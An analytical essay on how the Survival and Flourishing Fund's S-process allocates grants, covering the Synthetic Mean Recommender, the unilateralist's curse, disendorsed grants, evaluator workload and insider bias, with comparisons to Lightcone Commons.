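A rule that rewards enthusiasm can leave projects that many people moderately like unfunded. Suppose all twelve evaluators rate a project four out of ten, and each spends their whole budget on projects they rate higher. The project gets nothing, even though nobody thinks it is bad. But a project that one evaluator rates ten and the other eleven rate zero gets funded, even though its average rating is below one.

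In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced the Synthetic Mean Recommender as a remedy, with its own budget. A plain average of the evaluators' numbers would give more influence to whoever wrote the largest ones, since each person uses their own scale. In 2025 SFF said it weighted the average to give every evaluator equal influence.

The Synthetic Mean partly restores the averaging that separate budgets were meant to avoid, but only 9% of the money was allocated through it in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Three organisations received money only through the Synthetic Mean in 2024: The Future Society, which works on AI policy ($97,000); Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank ($70,000); and History Lab at Columbia University ($27,000). This suggests that individual evaluators do pass over projects with broad but mild support.

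In 2025 the Synthetic Mean's largest contributions went to organisations that also received some money from the tracks. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean, and the Centre for the Governance of AI got $431,000 of its $756,000. Both had accepted most of their funding as matching pledges that pay 25 cents for each dollar raised elsewhere. The algorithm's boost for matching pledges may partly explain their high averages.

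A high average doesn't have to mean wide agreement, either, because a few very keen evaluators can raise it a lot. The largest payment from the Synthetic Mean in 2024 was $119,000 to the AI Objectives Institute, which only the Fairness Track also funded.

Zeros in the Synthetic Mean's column are harder to interpret. PIBBSS and MIRI may have had low averages, or the Freedom Track may already have given them so much that another dollar looked less useful there than elsewhere. The Future Society received $97,000 in 2024, all from the Synthetic Mean, and $336,000 in 2025, all from the Freedom Track. At least one evaluator evidently championed it in 2025, and the zero from the Synthetic Mean that year doesn't show that its general reputation had fallen.

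The Survival and Flourishing Fund could answer much of this question with data it already has. It reran the 2025 simulation for larger budgets, and it could rerun it with the whole budget allocated by the Synthetic Mean to see which projects would lose their grants. The result would still understate the effect of groupthink, because the evaluators had already discussed the projects and revised their curves.

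## What goes wrong when one supporter is enough?

A rule that lets one evaluator rescue an overlooked project also lets one evaluator fund a harmful one, such as a project that brings dangerous AI closer. SFF's evaluators disagreed about a lot in 2021, but they all thought it was bad to speed up the development of AI with human-level abilities. An evaluator could still fund a project that does this by overrating its safety benefits.

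If each of six evaluators has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one will make that mistake, and about a 0.1% chance that at least four will.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best, the most optimistic of them decides. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected them to do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

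In the paper's model, each person's estimate of a project is its true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50% with four people and 65% with six, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. A veto has the same flaw in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

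The paper's remedies include a majority vote and letting one person decide, picked by an arbitrary rule such as who is tallest. Both do well in the model, where people are as likely to underrate a project as to overrate it. A majority vote does much worse if most evaluators underrate odd projects. The table combines the 10% chance above with the earlier example, in which each evaluator has a 30% chance of seeing the merit of a good but odd project.

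| Rule | Good project gets funded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter out of six is enough | 88% | 47% |
| Two of six must support it | 58% | 11% |
| Four of six must support it | 7% | 0.1% |
| One evaluator, picked in advance, decides | 30% | 10% |

If there is enough money for everything, requiring one supporter is better than requiring four unless the harmful proposals would together do at least 1.7 times as much harm as the good ones would do good. With ten good odd proposals for every harmful one, each harmful one would have to do about 17 times as much harm as a good one does good. A wasteful grant wouldn't come close to that, but one that contributed to a catastrophe could. Requiring two supporters is a possible compromise. It loses about a third of the good projects that one supporter would have funded and stops about three-quarters of the harmful ones.

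The table assumes that evaluators fund everything they think is good, but whether they can depends on how much money they have. In 2021, by Zvi's account, an applicant mostly had to convince one evaluator that a grant was better than doing nothing. In 2024, Zvi knew he couldn't fund every project that made him think "shut up and take my money". A tight budget helps keep out harmful projects, because they then have to look excellent to someone. If the six people in the model fund only what they rate at 1 or higher, a project with a true value of −1 gets funded 13% of the time instead of 65%.

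Bostrom and colleagues calculate that people who understand the curse should raise their threshold for acting in much the same way, to 0.54 when two people can act and to 1 when four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all agents, however they reason.

Speculation grants are more exposed to the curse than the main round. If each of about 40 Speculators had just a 1% chance of backing a particular harmful project, the project would have a 33% chance of finding a backer. An organisation also keeps its speculation grant if the main round's evaluators disagree with it. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had $480,000 in speculation grants, but the main round recommended only $32,000.

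The Survival and Flourishing Fund puts the total excess of this kind at $0.85 million for 2024, and it was $0.59 million in 2025. These figures measure how much more optimistic Speculators were than the later evaluators, not harm. The 2024 total also seems to leave out organisations that received nothing in the main round, since the gaps for the listed grants add up to the full amount.

### Objections that the formula ignores

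Zvi generally thinks that society stops people from acting on their own far more than it should, but he wrote after the 2021 round that the S-process went to the opposite extreme. A project could easily get money even when the group as a whole thought it was very harmful. Value curves couldn't go below zero, so the formula couldn't account for this opposition. Objectors could only try to persuade the project's champion or use the "ultimatum", which nobody did.

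In the model, replacing negative ratings with zeros can change whether a grant looks worthwhile. Assume that projects are worth zero on average and that their true values vary as much as the evaluators' errors do. An evaluator who rates a project at 1.5 should expect it to be worth only 0.75, because high ratings are partly luck. If the other five evaluators each rate it at −0.5, the best combined estimate is −0.14, and the champion should drop it. But if those five ratings appear as zeros, the combined estimate is 0.21 and the grant looks worthwhile.

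Zvi therefore proposed letting evaluators enter negative values that everyone could see. This would give champions the missing information, but objectors make mistakes too. In 2021 he first thought that Ought, a nonprofit building research tools with the language model GPT-3, was doing net harm. He expected its tools to speed up superficial research more than original thinking. He later decided it was probably good on balance, though he was still unsure what it was doing. An early negative score from him might have discouraged someone who understood Ought better from supporting it.

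Letting negative values reduce a grant would be riskier, because evaluators' numbers have no common scale. If the software added them up, an objector could enter −10 to cancel a champion's 10, the champion could raise the 10 to 100, and whoever exaggerated more would win. Zvi found no formula that avoided this kind of problem. The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly addresses this by giving every evaluator equal influence over the average, but with negative values an evaluator could use most of that influence to block a single project.

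He also wanted evaluators to choose how to take account of an objection, and to record whether it had changed their own view or they were deferring to a colleague. Without that record, a project that three people drop because a fourth dislikes it appears to have four critics, although only one may have looked into it. But this remedy relies on the champion being willing to listen, and the champion is the person who finds the project most convincing.

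His other suggestion, to fund the consensus choices first, mainly addresses free-riding. A champion would still have money left for a harmful project.

Evaluators in Lightcone Commons state the order in which they would spend money, so they have no obvious way to give a project a negative value. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka hopes that people with very different worldviews will criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of whatever they agree on.

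### Is the alternative any safer?

Donors who give separately face the same curse, usually with less information. Zvi acknowledged that the evaluators mostly wouldn't have noticed the problem if they hadn't been in a process together. In the S-process, an evaluator who champions a grant can at least hear objections before the money goes out.

The funder also has the final say. If Tallinn reviewed every grant independently and had the same 10% chance of being fooled, a harmful project's chance of being funded would fall from 47% to about 5%. But a funder with time to do that would have much less need for evaluators. The safeguard also weakens as more funders join. Funders on Lightcone Commons can withhold their own money but can't block another's grant, so a harmful project needs only one willing funder.

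The historical evidence for restraint is also weak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past because other pressures made people too deferential. If those pressures are still strong among donors, a process that leans towards action could improve the balance.

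### Grants that evaluators disowned

An SFF evaluator who objects to a grant can have it marked with an asterisk, which SFF calls a disendorsement, but the grant still goes ahead. Only three of the 168 recommendations in 2024 and 2025 were marked. They totaled $816,000, or about 1.5% of the money recommended.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Source of the money | Objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter Cities Institute | 2024 | $119,000 | Freedom Track | Two |
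| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | Main Track ($559,000), Synthetic Mean ($108,000) | Two or more |
| Zig Zag Technology | 2025 | $30,000 | Freedom Track | One |

When a project draws an objection, its funding doesn't always come from a lone enthusiast. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part of the money for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, came through the average of all the evaluators' curves. But that average may overstate support for a disputed project. If curves still stop at zero, an evaluator who objects to the project lowers the average no more than one who thinks it is useless.

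The asterisks come without reasons, and someone can object to a grant without believing it is dangerous. The Charter Cities Institute supports new cities that operate under the rules of richer countries. When Zvi spoke to its staff in 2021, he liked the idea but concluded that they weren't doing the part he thought mattered for the long-term future. The objectors in 2024 may have thought it was outside SFF's mission.

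An evaluator may object to a grant even if it has no asterisk. The AI Objectives Institute's 2024 grant has none, although Zvi was an evaluator that year and had been ready to use his veto against the institute in 2021. He may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that a public objection wasn't worth making.

### Too many applications and too little time

Champions and objectors both need time to investigate, and they have very little. In 2024, when about $1 million depended on his choices alone, Zvi compared the work to blitz chess. He gave a rough rating after a single reading to any application that seemed unlikely to reach his bar. He emailed contacts about some of the others and phoned a number of applicants, but even the best cases mostly got little more than a call of 30 to 60 minutes. After the 2021 round, he wrote that some applicants had received six- or seven-figure grants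 based on remarkably little.

The sums have since grown. If SFF's 2026 Main Round were divided equally among the twelve planned evaluators, each would have a budget of $5.3 million, or about $177,000 for each of the 30 hours they were supposed to spend. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. He complained that its procedures made evaluators return to all of them several times, often unproductively. He also endorsed the specific criticisms in a post by another critic, Zack, but still viewed SFF positively.

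Any part-time panel would struggle with this workload. Separate budgets make the consequences worse in one respect, because an evaluator can fund a project without anyone else agreeing that they have checked it enough. But separate budgets also make the work easier to divide, because a good project needs only one well-informed evaluator, rather than the four of six who would have to know it well enough to support it under a majority rule.

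SFF's tracks gave up some of the advantage of dividing the work. If twelve evaluators divided 120 applications among themselves, each would have ten and could spend three hours per application. Three evaluators working apart from the rest would have 40 each and, in the same total time, could spend only 45 minutes per application. Zvi found in 2024 that being cut off from the other tracks made it hard to divide the work properly.

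Lightcone Commons drops the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule that evaluators must at least skim every eligible application, so evaluators can keep to subjects they know. Mowshowitz plans to leave out most applications outside his main interests.

Having two evaluators spend longer on each project, instead of six looking quickly, could make decisions more accurate. If the extra time cut each evaluator's chance of being fooled by a harmful project from 10% to 5%, that project's chance of finding a supporter would fall from 47% to about 10%. If the extra time also raised each evaluator's chance of recognising a good project from 30% to 50%, that project's chance of finding a supporter would fall from 88% to 75%. However, a project outside every evaluator's specialism might get no reader at all.

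### Being known to an evaluator

Evaluators who are short of time rely on people they know. In 2024, Zvi was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as an achievement he could verify or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He asked himself whether this disadvantaged outsiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough. In 2021, he had also noticed that contacts help applicants find out about a round and learn how to approach it, and that evaluators are more comfortable with names they recognize.

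An applicant without contacts may also find it harder to answer criticism in time. In 2021 evaluators faulted ALLFED for not lowering its estimate of the risk of nuclear war as years passed without one. ALLFED replied publicly after the round that the study it relied on had already allowed for this, so adjusting again would count the same evidence twice.

A committee short of time would favour insiders too, but with separate budgets, one contact can be enough to win a grant. This helps a little-known project that only one evaluator admires, though it also means that an evaluator who wrongly trusts a friend can give that friend a large grant.

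Conflict-of-interest rules work against applicants with very close ties to evaluators. In 2021, Zvi had to stay out of decisions on the Median Foundation as well as Lightcone, and he considered this completely necessary. Losing one vote in six rarely changes a majority decision, but under separate budgets a recusal can remove a project's only supporter. Any evaluators who fund the project instead may know it less well. As a tactic, Zvi advised applicants to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest.

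The rules may also miss conflicts that involve two grants. Evaluators sometimes run organisations that apply, and two of them could in principle agree to fund each other's. On a six-person panel that decides by majority, they would need at least two more votes. With separate budgets they would need nobody else's approval, and a rule that only stops evaluators from funding their own organisations wouldn't prevent the trade. Zvi reported no such trades in 2021 and had only praise for the other evaluators' conduct.

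### Paying for more scrutiny

After the 2021 round, Zvi said that if he did it again he would hire people to investigate every applicant before the evaluators started. They would put the information into a consistent form, look more closely at possible large grants, answer evaluators' questions and check their notes for mistakes. He worried most that this would favour projects whose merits an assistant could easily assess.

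SFF has since added the speculation-grant filter, but it doesn't seem to have adopted this proposal in full. In 2026 Mowshowitz still listed better use of human assistance among the things that could have improved the round. He did find that AI tools helped a lot, and that improvements made during the round brought large gains.

In the comments on *Lightcone Commons*, an organiser of SFF's rounds estimated that SFF had used AI in the process in five to ten ways that year. One tool compares evaluators' notes with a checklist of seven features found in the most useful past notes, and suggests improvements. Habryka had claimed that a rubric was compulsory, based on what a recent evaluator told him, but he removed the claim when the organiser didn't recognise it. The organiser guessed that the evaluator had meant this checklist, which was only a nudge. Better notes help other evaluators follow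 a champion's reasoning, but they don't replace an independent check of the applicant's claims.

Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $20,000 on $1 million. This should make it easier for them to spend more time on the work, but an evaluator earns nothing by advising a funder to save the money for a later round.
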